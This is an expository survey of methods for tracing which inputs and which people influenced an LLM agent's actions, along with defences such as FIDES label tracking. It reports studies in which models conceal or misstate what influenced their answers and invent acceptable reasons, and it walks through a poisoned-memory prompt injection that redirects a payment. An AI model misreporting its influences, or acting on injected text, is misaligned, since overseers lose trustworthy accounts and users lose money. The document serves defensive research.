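Each token enters the model as an *embedding*, a list of numbers. A *gradient* measures how fast an output score, such as the log-probability of a word, changes when those numbers change slightly. After an ordinary forward pass, a single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for every token in every source.

The problem is that the effect of a small change can differ greatly from the effect of removal. Suppose x describes how strongly the directory entry is present in the invoice agent's input, from 0 (removed) to 1 (as it was), and the probability of paying the listed account is

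p(x) = 1 − e^(−10x)

The probability is 0.99995 with the entry and zero without it, so the payment depended completely on the entry. But the curve's slope at x = 1 is only 10e^(−10), or about 0.00045, so a ranking by gradient would put the entry near the bottom. Weakening the entry by half would still leave a probability of 0.993.

Using log-odds would solve the problem in this example, because their slope at x = 1 is about 10. The flatness here comes only from converting the model's scores into probabilities. Log-odds wouldn't help if the flatness arose inside the network, for instance because an internal signal had already reached its maximum.

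*Integrated gradients* handle flat regions by averaging the slope along a path from a blank input to the real one. In the example, the average slope between x = 0 and x = 1 is 0.99995, which exactly equals the effect of removing the entry. Averaging the slope at just 20 evenly spaced points gives a close approximation, 0.99. If two entries held the same number, so that p = 1 − e^(−10(x₁ + x₂)), integrated gradients would assign half the effect to each, as the Shapley value does. However, the intermediate points are blends of an embedding and a blank that correspond to no actual text, and the model may behave oddly on them.

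Most gradient methods explain the score of one chosen word. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, extend them to other properties of a prediction. Just before it predicts a token, the model holds a vector y, from which it computes the scores of all possible next tokens. The *Jacobian* Jₜ records how each number in y responds to each number in the embedding of input token t. The influence of token t is then

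influence(t) = ‖vᵀJₜ‖

where v is a direction that the investigator chooses. The score is proportional to the furthest that a tiny change to token t could push y in that direction. There are three choices of v:

- *Semantic Scope* uses the direction that raises one particular token's score, such as the first digit of the account number.
- *Fisher Scope* uses the direction in which a small push alters the whole probability distribution the most. It suits translation, where several next words may be equally good.
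- *Temperature Scope* uses the direction of y itself. Making y longer scales up every score and concentrates the probability on fewer tokens, so this measures the effect on the model's uncertainty.

Fisher Scope uses the curvature of the overall change in the output distribution, because the gradient of that change is always zero at the original input. The change is zero there and moving away can only increase it, so the curve is flat at that point. Fisher Scope can compute the curvature from the model's final scores, so it still takes only one backward pass.

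In one example, a small Llama model predicted that the subject of a sentence was a liberal, and Semantic Scope traced that prediction to "Columbia". It traced the prediction "conservative" to "the South". For an agent, Temperature Scope might help find the text that made a model uncertain between two accounts.

Liu and colleagues tested the scopes on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using 1,000 passages from each of two tasks. They blanked out the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and combined the falls in the correct word's log-probability into one score. The best scope beat the best older gradient method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, though often by a small margin. Fisher Scope scored 1.32 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama on a word-prediction task, compared with 1.28 for multiplying the gradient by the embedding and 0.26 for choosing tokens at random.

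Integrated gradients did worse than the simpler multiplication in six of the 12 combinations and clearly better in only one. This may be because flat regions are not the main source of error in practice, or because the unnatural intermediate inputs reduce accuracy as much as the averaging improves it.

The backward pass itself was fast, taking 0.027 seconds in one short example, against 0.069 for the forward pass. But the passages in these tests were short too. When Wang and colleagues tested a plain gradient on contexts of thousands of words, it found almost none of the planted instructions in MuSiQue. Jacobian Scopes may do better, but someone would have to test them on contexts that long. Their scores are also lengths, which have no sign, so they can show that the stranger's email affected the payment but not whether it made the payment more or less likely.

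### What models report about their influences

Asking a model what influenced its output is easy, but the reply is also generated text, and ordinary training doesn't check it against the computation that produced the original output. To test such explanations, researchers add something to the input, confirm that it changes the output, and check whether the model's explanation includes it.

Citations are the most common way for a model to report which inputs it used. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation *faithful* if the cited document supports the statement and the model relied on it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, looked for unfaithful citations. They had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answer questions from five passages, took four consecutive words from its answer, and added them to a passage it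 had not cited. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker. After the change, it cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, even though the Ledger article was still there.

The citation moved to the altered passage for 9–15% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 3% on a set drawn from the web. Three agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better overall. Khan and Bhuyan also swapped in unrelated passages without planting any words, and the models cited these in only 17 of 7,625 cases, so the planted words caused nearly all of the movement. This shows that a few matching words can attract a citation, but it doesn't prove that the model ignored the altered passage while answering the second time. To test that, Khan and Bhuyan would have had to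 remove the passage and score the answer again.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an investigator can read this reasoning for signs of what influenced the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer. One hint cited a Stanford professor, another claimed the model had chosen that answer before, and another quoted a stolen answer key. Young counted only the 10,276 cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, so the hint very probably mattered in nearly all of them.

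The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in an average of 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The rate was not reliably higher for larger models. It was 79.4% when the hint was the stolen answer key but only 35.5% when it was the model's own supposed earlier answer. This low rate is a concern for anyone auditing an agent, because an agent's context is full of its own earlier messages.

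These rates depend heavily on how acknowledgements are judged. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the responses for the figures above. When Young instead used keyword matching backed by a panel of three other models, the average rose to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. It is easier for a model to mention the professor than to say that the professor's opinion settled its answer. The wording of the hints probably matters too. Chen and colleagues had earlier found a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, while Young, using more explicit hints, found 74.8%.

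Models mention a hint much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Users of commercial products often see only the answer. In a test with medical questions, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all usually followed a misleading hint. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never acknowledged it, while Claude did in 51% of cases.

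Models acknowledge hints more often when asked directly, but their answers aren't always accurate. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) also planted hints in questions, and tested 11 models. The models mentioned the hint unprompted in 20.7% of trials, a figure that can't be compared with Young's because it includes trials in which the hint had no effect. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they answered yes 99.4% of the time, but a model can notice a hint without being influenced by it. When told to look for hints before answering, models also reported one in 68.2% of the questions that contained none. They may likewise answer yes to a leading question when there was no hint, so the 99.4% needs to be compared with the rate for questions without hints.

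Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked models whether an added sentence had affected their choices. The models faced dilemmas, such as which of two groups to save, with a sentence added in favour of one option. Sometimes the sentence backfired and significantly increased choices of the other option. The models identified the sentence but denied that it had affected them in 78% of the backfire trials. The sentence rarely backfired with DeepSeek, but when it did, DeepSeek acknowledged the effect 92% of the time.

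A model's denials that a sentence influenced its choices may be more accurate than they seem. If the sentence raises the rate of some choice from 50% to 65%, then in 100 trials the model might have made 50 of those 65 choices anyway. The higher rate shows that the sentence had an effect across the trials, but not which choices it changed. To check a denial about a particular output, an investigator should measure how the probability of that output changes when the sentence is removed.

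Models also give poor accounts of their own reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a sentence into the reasoning of three models as they answered questions such as who the five greatest scientists of the 20th century were. For that question, the sentence gave a reason to leave out Einstein, who otherwise appeared in more than 99% of lists. With the sentence inserted, Einstein and the equivalent items in other questions appeared in only 7–44% of lists, depending on the model and the reason.

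Hao and colleagues then asked why the item was missing. When the planted reason was hatred of humans, the three models disclosed it in 1%, 5% and 18% of cases. When the reason was milder, such as pseudoscientists' misuse of Einstein's name, they disclosed it in 14%, 35% and 71%. Otherwise they usually invented a more acceptable reason, for example that they had wanted a wider range of fields. Anyone who repeats this test on an agent should check that the earlier reasoning is still in the input when they ask, because chat software often deletes it between turns and the model would then have to guess.

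Asking the model what it would have answered with a different input is more precise, because the investigator can run that input and compare. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) applies this to models that read both images and text. Each model saw only one of the two and predicted the answer it would give with both. In a check of two models with several wordings of the question, the real answers changed more than predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons and less in 4. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models were better at naming edits that would change their decisions. But prompting them with a rationale made their explanations more like human ones and less accurate.

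A model's explanations can be useful even when they are inaccurate. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that people were better at predicting a model's answers to altered questions after reading its explanations.

Training can also improve a model's account of what influenced its output. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran ablations, then trained models to predict the results when asked questions such as "if this hint were removed, how would the answer change?" A model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model learned to explain it, which suggests that the model used some information about its own workings.

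Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found stronger evidence of this in *Introspective Coupling*. Training a model to explain itself also changes its behaviour slightly, so some of the training explanations become out of date. When the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals. Its training data included no correct explanations of that new behaviour. The effect disappeared when training no longer kept the model's behaviour close to the original.

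*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which researchers trained two models to make choices using random preferences, then asked how much weight they gave each factor. The reports correlated with the real weights at 0.54 and 0.50, and further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. The models may have been recalling a learned fact about themselves instead of observing the decision as they made it, but an accurate report would be useful to an investigator either way.

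A model's account can save work by suggesting which inputs to ablate. If the agent's account gives the directory entry as the reason for a payment, testing that claim takes one extra pass without the entry. The pass can confirm that the entry mattered, but it can't reveal a cause missing from the account.

| Method | Access needed | Cost per output | What it measures | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
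| Leave-one-out | Probability of a fixed text | One pass per source, plus one | Effect of removing one source | Misses sources that duplicate each other |
| ContextCite | Probability of a fixed text | 32 passes or more | Average effect of a source when others are missing | Hides interactions between sources |
| AT2 | Model parameters | Under half a pass, after training worth 64,000 | Predicted effect of ablation | Hides interactions between sources |
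| AttnTrace | Parameters of the model or a stand-in | 30 passes over shortened inputs | Attention to a source's most-attended tokens | Can credit text that drew attention without changing the output |
| Gradients and Jacobian Scopes | Model parameters | One forward and one backward pass | Effect of a very small change | Near zero where the response is flat; plain gradients fail on long inputs |
| Integrated gradients | Model parameters | About 20 forward and backward passes | Total change on a path from a blank input | Relies on inputs that match no real text |
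| Citations and written reasoning | Text only | Almost nothing | What the model writes about its sources | Leaves out real causes; citations can follow matching words |
| Direct questions | Text only | One more reply | What the model reports when asked | Denies real effects or reports causes that don't exist |

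## Tracing an action back through earlier steps to a principal

The methods so far score the text in the model's input when it produces an output. An agent writes much of that text itself as it reasons before acting, summarises what it reads and saves notes for later. Any of this text can pass on someone else's words, and a score for the last step will then point to the agent's own text. To find out whose words the agent acted on, an investigator has to trace that text back through the earlier steps.

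### A comment, a summary and a payment

Suppose the invoice agent reads the website of Alice's company during another task. A stranger has posted a comment there claiming that Alice's account number has changed. The agent summarises the page, including the new number, and saves the summary to its memory. A week later, in a new conversation, the user asks it to pay Alice's invoice. The agent uses the account number from its memory and pays the stranger.

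| Step | What the agent reads | What it writes | Chance that it passes on the false number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Web page with the comment | Summary | 80% |
| 2 | Summary | Memory entry | 90% |
| 3 | Memory entry and user's request | Payment call | 95% |

The comment leads to a wrong payment 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 68% of the time, and without it no money would go to that account. But an ablation at step 3 attributes the account number almost entirely to the memory entry. It can't attribute any of it to the comment, because the comment isn't in the input at that step. Even if the page were still in the input, deleting it would change little, since the memory entry repeats the number.

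The *direct effect* of the comment is the change from deleting it and keeping all the later text as it was. Its *total effect* is the change from deleting it and having the agent write all the later text again. Here the direct effect on the payment call is zero and the total effect is 68 percentage points.

An agent may follow its own text even when the original evidence is still in its context. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had two small Qwen models move files while respecting locks that changed during the task. When they gave an agent reasoning written for a history in which one lock had a different value, the agent acted on that reasoning instead of its own history.

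A document can also matter by changing what an agent looks for next. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes an agent looking for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. One passage names the governor, Linda Lingle, but not the party. The agent uses the name in its next search, which finds the party.

To see how common this is, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues deleted one document at a time from an agent's searches and reran the rest, collecting 23,322 results. A document's effect on the search had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how much it helped a model that saw only that document and the question. They classify 36% of the documents as helping the agent without helping that model. That figure is probably too high, because deleting a document made the final answer slightly better on average. Many deletions may simply have sent the search down a different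 path, for better or worse. Deleting documents already known to be irrelevant would have shown how often that happens.

### Tracing influence through generated text

One way to trace influence through a model's own text is to score each generated sentence against everything before it, then combine the scores along every path. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, call their version CAGE. It can use ablation, gradients or any other method that scores a single step:

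1. Score the influence of all the earlier sentences on each generated sentence.
2. Set negative scores to zero, and scale the rest so that the scores for each generated sentence add up to 1.
3. Multiply the scores along each path from a prompt sentence to the output, and add up the paths.

If A is the table of scaled scores, the total influence is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where A² covers paths with two links, A³ covers paths with three, and I is the identity matrix. The sum has a last term because a sentence can depend only on earlier ones.

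Suppose the poisoned payment had happened in a single conversation, with these scaled scores:

| Text to explain | Web page | User's request | Summary | Memory entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.9 | 0.1 | – | – |
| Memory entry | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | – |
| Payment call | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |

The page has a direct score of zero for the payment, but it gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 through the summary and the memory entry. The user's request gets the remaining 0.496 from its direct score of 0.3 and two longer paths.

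Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on maths problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. They checked whether the scores were spread evenly over the sentences the answer needed. Across four small models and five scoring methods, following the paths improved the result in 17 of 20 cases, with an average gain of 40%. CAGE also did better in all 40 removal tests on these problems.

Setting negative scores to zero hides any source that made the output less likely, such as a warning that nearly stopped the payment. Scaling the scores to add up to 1 turns them into shares, so a page can get half the credit for a step that would have gone almost the same way without it. Walker and Ewetz tried relaxing both rules, but got worse results.

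CAGE also assumes that a sentence passes on its influences in the same proportions to everything that uses it. If the user's request shaped the summary's wording and the comment supplied the number, CAGE traces a payment to both, even if the payment uses only the number. Tracing the number itself is safer than tracing the whole sentence.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, keep the scores as log-probabilities instead of turning them into shares. Their method, AttriCoT, models the log-probability of each reasoning step yₜ, averaged over its tokens, as a sum of contributions from earlier text:

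log p(yₜ) ≈ γₜ + Σ αₛₜ I(xₛ) + Σ βᵣₜ I(yᵣ)

The indicator I is 1 if a piece of text is present and 0 if it isn't. Each α is the contribution of one part of the prompt, each β is the contribution of one earlier reasoning step, and γₜ is the value with no earlier text. AttriCoT removes one piece at a time and runs the model once after each removal to get the new log-probability of every later step. It then fits the coefficients by linear regression. For a trace with 10 prompt sentences and 40 reasoning steps, AttriCoT therefore needs about 50 passes to score every pair.

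Wei and colleagues ran removal tests on four reasoning models and five sets of questions. On a set of school maths problems, AttriCoT scored 3–19% higher than the better version of Thought Anchors, a masking method that was its closest rival. (The paper's introduction reports a gain of 15–30%, which doesn't match its results table.) Asking a language model to rank the steps did much worse. Doubling the number of passes improved AttriCoT's scores by less than 1%.

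AttriCoT measures direct effects, because it keeps the later text fixed. Multiplying its coefficients along a path doesn't give total effects. If removing the comment lowers the summary's log-probability, the model is less likely to write those exact words, but it might still have written the same number in a different sentence. To find out, an investigator has to let the model write the summary again.

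### Replaying a run with one change

A *replay* returns the agent to an earlier point, changes one thing and lets it continue. Models usually sample their output, so two runs can differ by chance. The investigator therefore runs the changed and unchanged versions many times and compares how often each ends badly. In the example, the agent would pay the stranger in about 14 of 20 runs with the comment on the page and in none without it.

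*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool for testing how changes to an agent's run affect its outcome. The tool can resample the agent's action at a step, force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the history or switch to another model. To find the step that caused a failure, it resamples the action at each step in turn, runs the agent forward several times, and reports how much the rate of bad outcomes changes, with a confidence interval.

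Redrawing a step also redraws everything after it. Suppose an agent looks up an order, decides to give a refund it shouldn't, and issues the refund. Suppose also that it makes this wrong decision 30% of the time. Redrawing either the lookup or the decision prevents the refund in 70% of runs, because the agent decides again. Redrawing the refund call never prevents it, because the agent has already decided. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose effect is clearly above zero, which here is the decision.

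The step the tool identifies as responsible can depend on the number of runs. If a final check corrects the outcome in 10% of runs, its effect may be indistinguishable from zero with 20 runs but detectable with 200, in which case the tool would attribute the outcome to the check instead of the decision.

Redrawing also detects only steps that could have gone differently by chance. If the stranger's comment fools the agent every time, every redrawn run ends in the same bad payment, so no step seems to matter. To detect the comment's influence, the investigator has to replace the web page. Shah's tool allows this, but its automatic search for the responsible step relies on redrawing.

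Like leave-one-out scores, effects measured one step at a time can add up to more than the total effect. Suppose a failure occurs only when two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second and prevents the failure in 91% of runs, while redrawing only the second prevents it in 70%. Shah uses Shapley values to divide the 91% between the two steps. On a simulated agent with this structure, the tool gave them 0.44 and 0.45 and gave an irrelevant third step about zero. Shah checked the tool's accuracy only on simulations like this one.

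Replays need stand-ins for the real tools, so that a test doesn't send real money. Recorded results aren't enough, because they cover only the calls the agent made the first time. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes an approach that takes less work: editing the input at one decision and sampling only that decision. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), researchers change one of the model's earlier replies and replay the user's later messages unchanged, although a real user might have responded differently to the new reply.

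### Allowing for luck

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for steps in a failed run where a correction would have made the run succeed. A language model proposes three small corrections for each step. The step's *causal responsibility score* is 1 if any of them makes the run succeed, and 0 otherwise. CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (43%) this way, across maths, programming, web search and medical browsing.

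The score is weaker evidence of causation than its name suggests. For the search and browsing tasks, CausalFlow had a language model predict the result of a correction instead of rerunning the agent. The model proposing the corrections also saw the right answer, although it was instructed not to use it directly. Without the answer, performance fell by 21 percentage points on the web-search questions and 6 on the medical ones. A correction that includes the right answer could make a failed run succeed from almost any step, including one that had done no harm.

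CausalFlow also doesn't subtract the successes that would have come from trying again. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) add this control. They gave language models 62 failed runs by office agents and asked each model to choose one step in each run and replace the action taken there. Software then restored the agent to that point and ran it five times with the new action and five times with the original one. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

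When Canale and Soulis reran the agents from random steps without correcting anything, 27.7% of the reruns succeeded. If a rerun from any step had that chance of success, at least one of three uncorrected reruns would succeed 62% of the time, and the step would then count as responsible under a rule like CausalFlow's.

Even with this control, a successful repair doesn't prove that the agent went wrong at the repaired step. Canale and Soulis point out that the best step to repair may not be the one where the trouble began. The invoice agent could prevent the bad payment by checking the directory just before paying, even if the comment that caused it stayed the same. But a later repair isn't always better, and the score of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points when Canale and Soulis forced it to intervene at the last step.

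Five runs are enough to compare averages over many failures, but not to explain a single failure. One success in five runs is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 4% to 62%. An investigator with one important failure to explain should run each version at least 20 times, and more if the difference between versions is small.

### Checking that a replay matches the original

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a transcript can't establish that an agent failed because of something in its history. A reader can see that an error came before the failure, but not whether the agent would have failed anyway. They want investigators to freeze the agent partway through a run, change only the history it sees, and let it continue. They would also accept an estimate that takes less compute if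 someone had validated it against such replays.

They also ask investigators to measure how closely the restored agent matches the original. In their test, they saved 24 states of an environment in which tools failed at random, then continued from each state with a fixed script instead of a model. The five copies restored from each state always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time.

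The saved states had left out the original's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position, the copies matched the original in all 24 states. They would have missed the problem if they had compared the copies only with one another, or looked only at the final result, which was the same every time.

Investigators often can't replay a hosted model exactly. As Shah notes, its output can vary even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove random sampling, because the provider processes different users' requests together. In such cases, Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask for a statistical match, in which restored and original runs produce the same results at about the same rates. Checking this requires repeated runs without any edits. They found no such measurement in the earlier replay methods they reviewed, including Causal Agent Replay and CausalFlow.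 Canale and Soulis check that every earlier tool result matches byte for byte, which is easier because their test environment has no randomness.

Where a replay starts determines which effect it measures. A replay that starts just before the payment, with the memory entry edited, measures the effect of that entry. To measure the comment's total effect, the replay has to start before the agent read the page. If the agent had also copied the false number into the supplier database, correcting only its memory would leave the agent with two conflicting records, which it never had in the original run.

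An investigator can also keep the text the same and change its apparent author. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models openly corrected their own wrong claims more often, by 23–93 percentage points, when the claims were relabelled as text from a user, a tool or memory. A false claim may therefore get less scrutiny once the agent has repeated it in its own reasoning.

### Who set the constraint and who supplied the value

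Different parts of an action can have different sources. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that cancels a reservation. The airline's policy set the conditions for cancelling, the customer confirmed the decision, and the reservation number came from the customer's original request. The correct answer to an auditor therefore depends on whether the auditor asks who set the conditions or who supplied the number. In the poisoned invoice run, the user decided that Alice should be paid, and the stranger supplied the account number.

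Liu and colleagues' method takes the auditor's question as an input. It compares the real action with an alternative that leaves out the part the auditor asked about. If the auditor asked about the reservation number, the alternative is to proceed without committing to that number. The method uses gradients from a small open model to find which earlier text most affects the choice between the two, giving extra weight to words related to the question. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and doesn't require access to the model that acted.

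Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,396 such questions about recorded agent runs and tested their method on 1,041 of them. A combination of three small models found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models they tested. The averages hide large differences between types of question:

| Question | Three small models combined | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
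|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure led to the action? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to the unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

When the small models got the origin of a value wrong, they chose a later mention of it 73% of the time. In one case, a tool result first supplied a ZIP code at step 12, but the method picked step 17, where the agent used it again. For exact values such as account numbers, it makes sense to search the log for the value's first appearance before using any model. The search may still miss a value that the agent calculated or reworded.

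These reference answers identify what the visible record supports, which may not be what a replay would show to be the cause. A language model drafted them and people checked them, but in 17.6% of cases at least one reviewer saw a plausible alternative source. Liu and colleagues say that their traces don't establish causes inside the model or assign responsibility. An investigator can still use such a trace to decide what to change in a replay.

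### From text to the person who wrote it

When a trace reaches a piece of text, the investigator must find out who wrote it. The message's role isn't enough to identify the writer, because a tool result from an email search, for example, contains the words of whoever sent the emails. Software should record the writer of each span when it fetches the text, because the boundaries between different writers' text are hard to recover later.

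To measure one principal's influence, the investigator ablates everything that principal wrote at once, since scoring each passage separately would miss the influence of duplicated content. Text that the agent derived from the principal's words, such as a summary, is harder to handle because it may mix several people's contributions. It's usually cleaner to remove the principal's original words and rerun the agent from that point than to separate the contributions within the summary.

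Anyone can type a name into a document, so evidence of who wrote it has to come from outside the text. A chat message can be tied to a login, a database record to an edit log, and an email to a digital signature. None of these proves who wrote the text. The digital signature on a company's email usually shows that the company's server sent the message, not which employee typed it, and a login identifies an account that someone else may have taken over. If a website lets anyone comment without an account, the trace of a comment ends with an unknown person, and the investigator should report that instead of naming the company that hosts the page.

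Some text has more than one writer. Suppose Bob writes a supplier record and Carol later changes the account number. The version history shows who wrote what, and an investigator can restore Bob's version and rerun the agent to measure the effect of Carol's edit.

Shapley values split credit between two people without showing whether the action needed both of their contributions. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem using *minimal sufficient coalitions*, which are groups of principals who can bring about a result together, but not if any member drops out. For example, a payment might need a request from a case handler and approval from a reviewer. The paper uses coalitions to describe what a system allows, but an investigator could report influence on a single run in the same way. The entry would be {Bob, Carol} if the payment needed both contributions,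 or {Bob} and {Carol} separately if either was enough.

AuthorityLens also counts an AI assistant as a principal, which makes sense for studying who can approve or carry out an action. But using that definition for tracing would stop the search too early. The assistant wrote the memory entry that led to Alice's money going to the wrong account, but it got the account number from the stranger.

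## Counting every party that could have affected an action

Tracing explains an action after the agent has taken it. A system that must decide whether to let a payment through can't wait for twenty replays, and a replay tests only the text the investigator gives it. Label tracking identifies everyone who could have affected the action, without running the model again.

### How labels combine

Software can attach a label to a piece of data to record where the data came from or who may see it. The simplest labels for origin are *trusted* and *untrusted*. When software makes new data from several inputs, the new data takes their combined label, so a single untrusted input makes the result untrusted.

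This requires an ordering of labels, from less to more restrictive, and a rule for combining any two. The combined label, or *join*, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both of the original labels. Dorothy Denning described this way of organising labels, called a *lattice*, in 1976.

Labels can also name people. Lists of possible writers combine by union, so they grow as an agent combines more documents. This is why all four people in the earlier example from Costa and colleagues could have contributed to the combined text. Secrecy labels list the people who may read a document. These lists combine by intersection, so they shrink as documents are added. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read text made from both.

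In ordinary software, a tracker can record which variables each line of code uses. A language model mixes everything in its input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper on applying traditional security methods to agents, lists separating the information flows inside a model as an open research problem. The safe rule is therefore to give the model's output the join of every label in its input.

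Label tracking assumes that everything the model read could have influenced the action, so it gives an upper bound on the parties that did. If the input labels are correct, every party that contributed text to the output appears on its label, but the label may also include parties that had no real way to change anything.

In the invoice example, suppose the user's request and the directory entry are trusted, while the terms document and the stranger's email are untrusted. The payment call is then untrusted, even though the money went to Alice and deleting the email would have changed nothing.

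### How FIDES checks a tool call

FIDES, the agent design that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, applies these rules to the agent loop. Its *planner* is the software that decides whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. In the basic version, each round works as follows:

1. The planner adds the latest message to the conversation and joins its label with the conversation's label.
2. The model reads the conversation, and its reply takes the joined label.
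3. If the reply is a tool call, software compares the call's labels with a policy before running anything.
4. If the call passes, the tool runs. Its result takes the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any data the tool read. Anything the tool wrote takes the same label.

The check doesn't use a language model, so the same labels always lead to the same decision, whatever an email says. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. An integrity policy permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. A confidentiality policy permits the agent to send data only to people entitled to read it. The confidentiality policy can't stop an injected instruction from triggering a message, but it limits the damage because the message can only reach people allowed to read it.

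Under the integrity policy, the invoice agent can't pay anyone once it has read the stranger's email. FIDES avoids this with *hidden variables*. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation, the planner stores the data in memory and shows the model only a variable name. The model sees a name like "#read_emails_0.body" in place of the email's text, and another name in place of the terms document's text. It then writes the payment call from the user's request and the directory entry, and the call passes the check. The stranger's words can't have affected the call because the model never read them.

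The model can still use hidden text. If the user asks it to forward three emails to a colleague, it can call the messaging tool with the variable's name as the message, and software then fills in the contents. The choice of tool and recipient is trusted and only the message is untrusted, so a policy can allow the call. To summarise the emails, the planner can pass the variable to an isolated model that has no tools and stores its answer in another variable. An injected instruction could still ruin the summary, for instance by making it blank, but couldn't change who receives the summary.

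Hidden variables don't help when the agent's next step depends on their contents. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any email contains a meeting request. To check, the planner can read the variable, which makes the whole conversation untrusted, or it can query the isolated model for a restricted answer such as true or false, which a policy may accept.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. They treated a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 injections succeeded. With hidden variables but no policy check, 21 still succeeded because the model could open a variable and follow instructions inside it. A simpler defence, which asks the model at the start to discard tools it won't need, allowed 20. With the policy check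 on, no injection succeeded against FIDES.

That zero depends on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three, which Costa and colleagues discounted after inspecting them. Across FIDES and the other designs, most of the discounted cases were tool calls that AgentDojo counted even though the policy blocked them, actions that the policy permitted, such as sending a Slack message with no link, or injections that altered some text without changing which tools ran. The result therefore shows that no attack broke the policies, not that no attack had any effect.

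The checks also stopped many legitimate tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking. The ordinary agent has no hidden variables.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

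With checks on, FIDES completed an average of 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent. The difference grew to 16 points with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. FIDES did worse on travel tasks because the policy allows many travel tools in untrusted conversations as long as no private data leaves. The checks therefore didn't lower the ordinary agent's score, while FIDES still had to handle variables, which GPT-4o often did badly. With o1, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

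A better model can't recover all of the lost tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to schedule a payment. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment even though the user asked for it. The labels record where the text came from, but not the user's decision to rely on it.

### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

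The strongest property that label tracking aims for is *noninterference*, which means that no change to the inputs being guarded against can change the protected outputs. For secrecy, two runs with the same public inputs must produce identical public outputs, even if their secret inputs differ. For trust, replacing the stranger's email with any other text must leave every output marked trusted unchanged.

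FIDES guarantees a weaker property called *explicit secrecy*, which requires that the sequence of tool calls the agent made would have had the same effect on public data whatever the secrets were. This still allows the secrets to affect which sequence the agent chooses.

For example, suppose an agent reads a confidential medical letter. If the diagnosis is serious, the agent calls a tool that takes no arguments and sets the user's public calendar to "away". Explicit secrecy holds because the tool always writes the same word and copies nothing from the letter. But a colleague who sees the calendar can infer something about the diagnosis. Noninterference fails because a letter with a milder diagnosis would have left the calendar unchanged.

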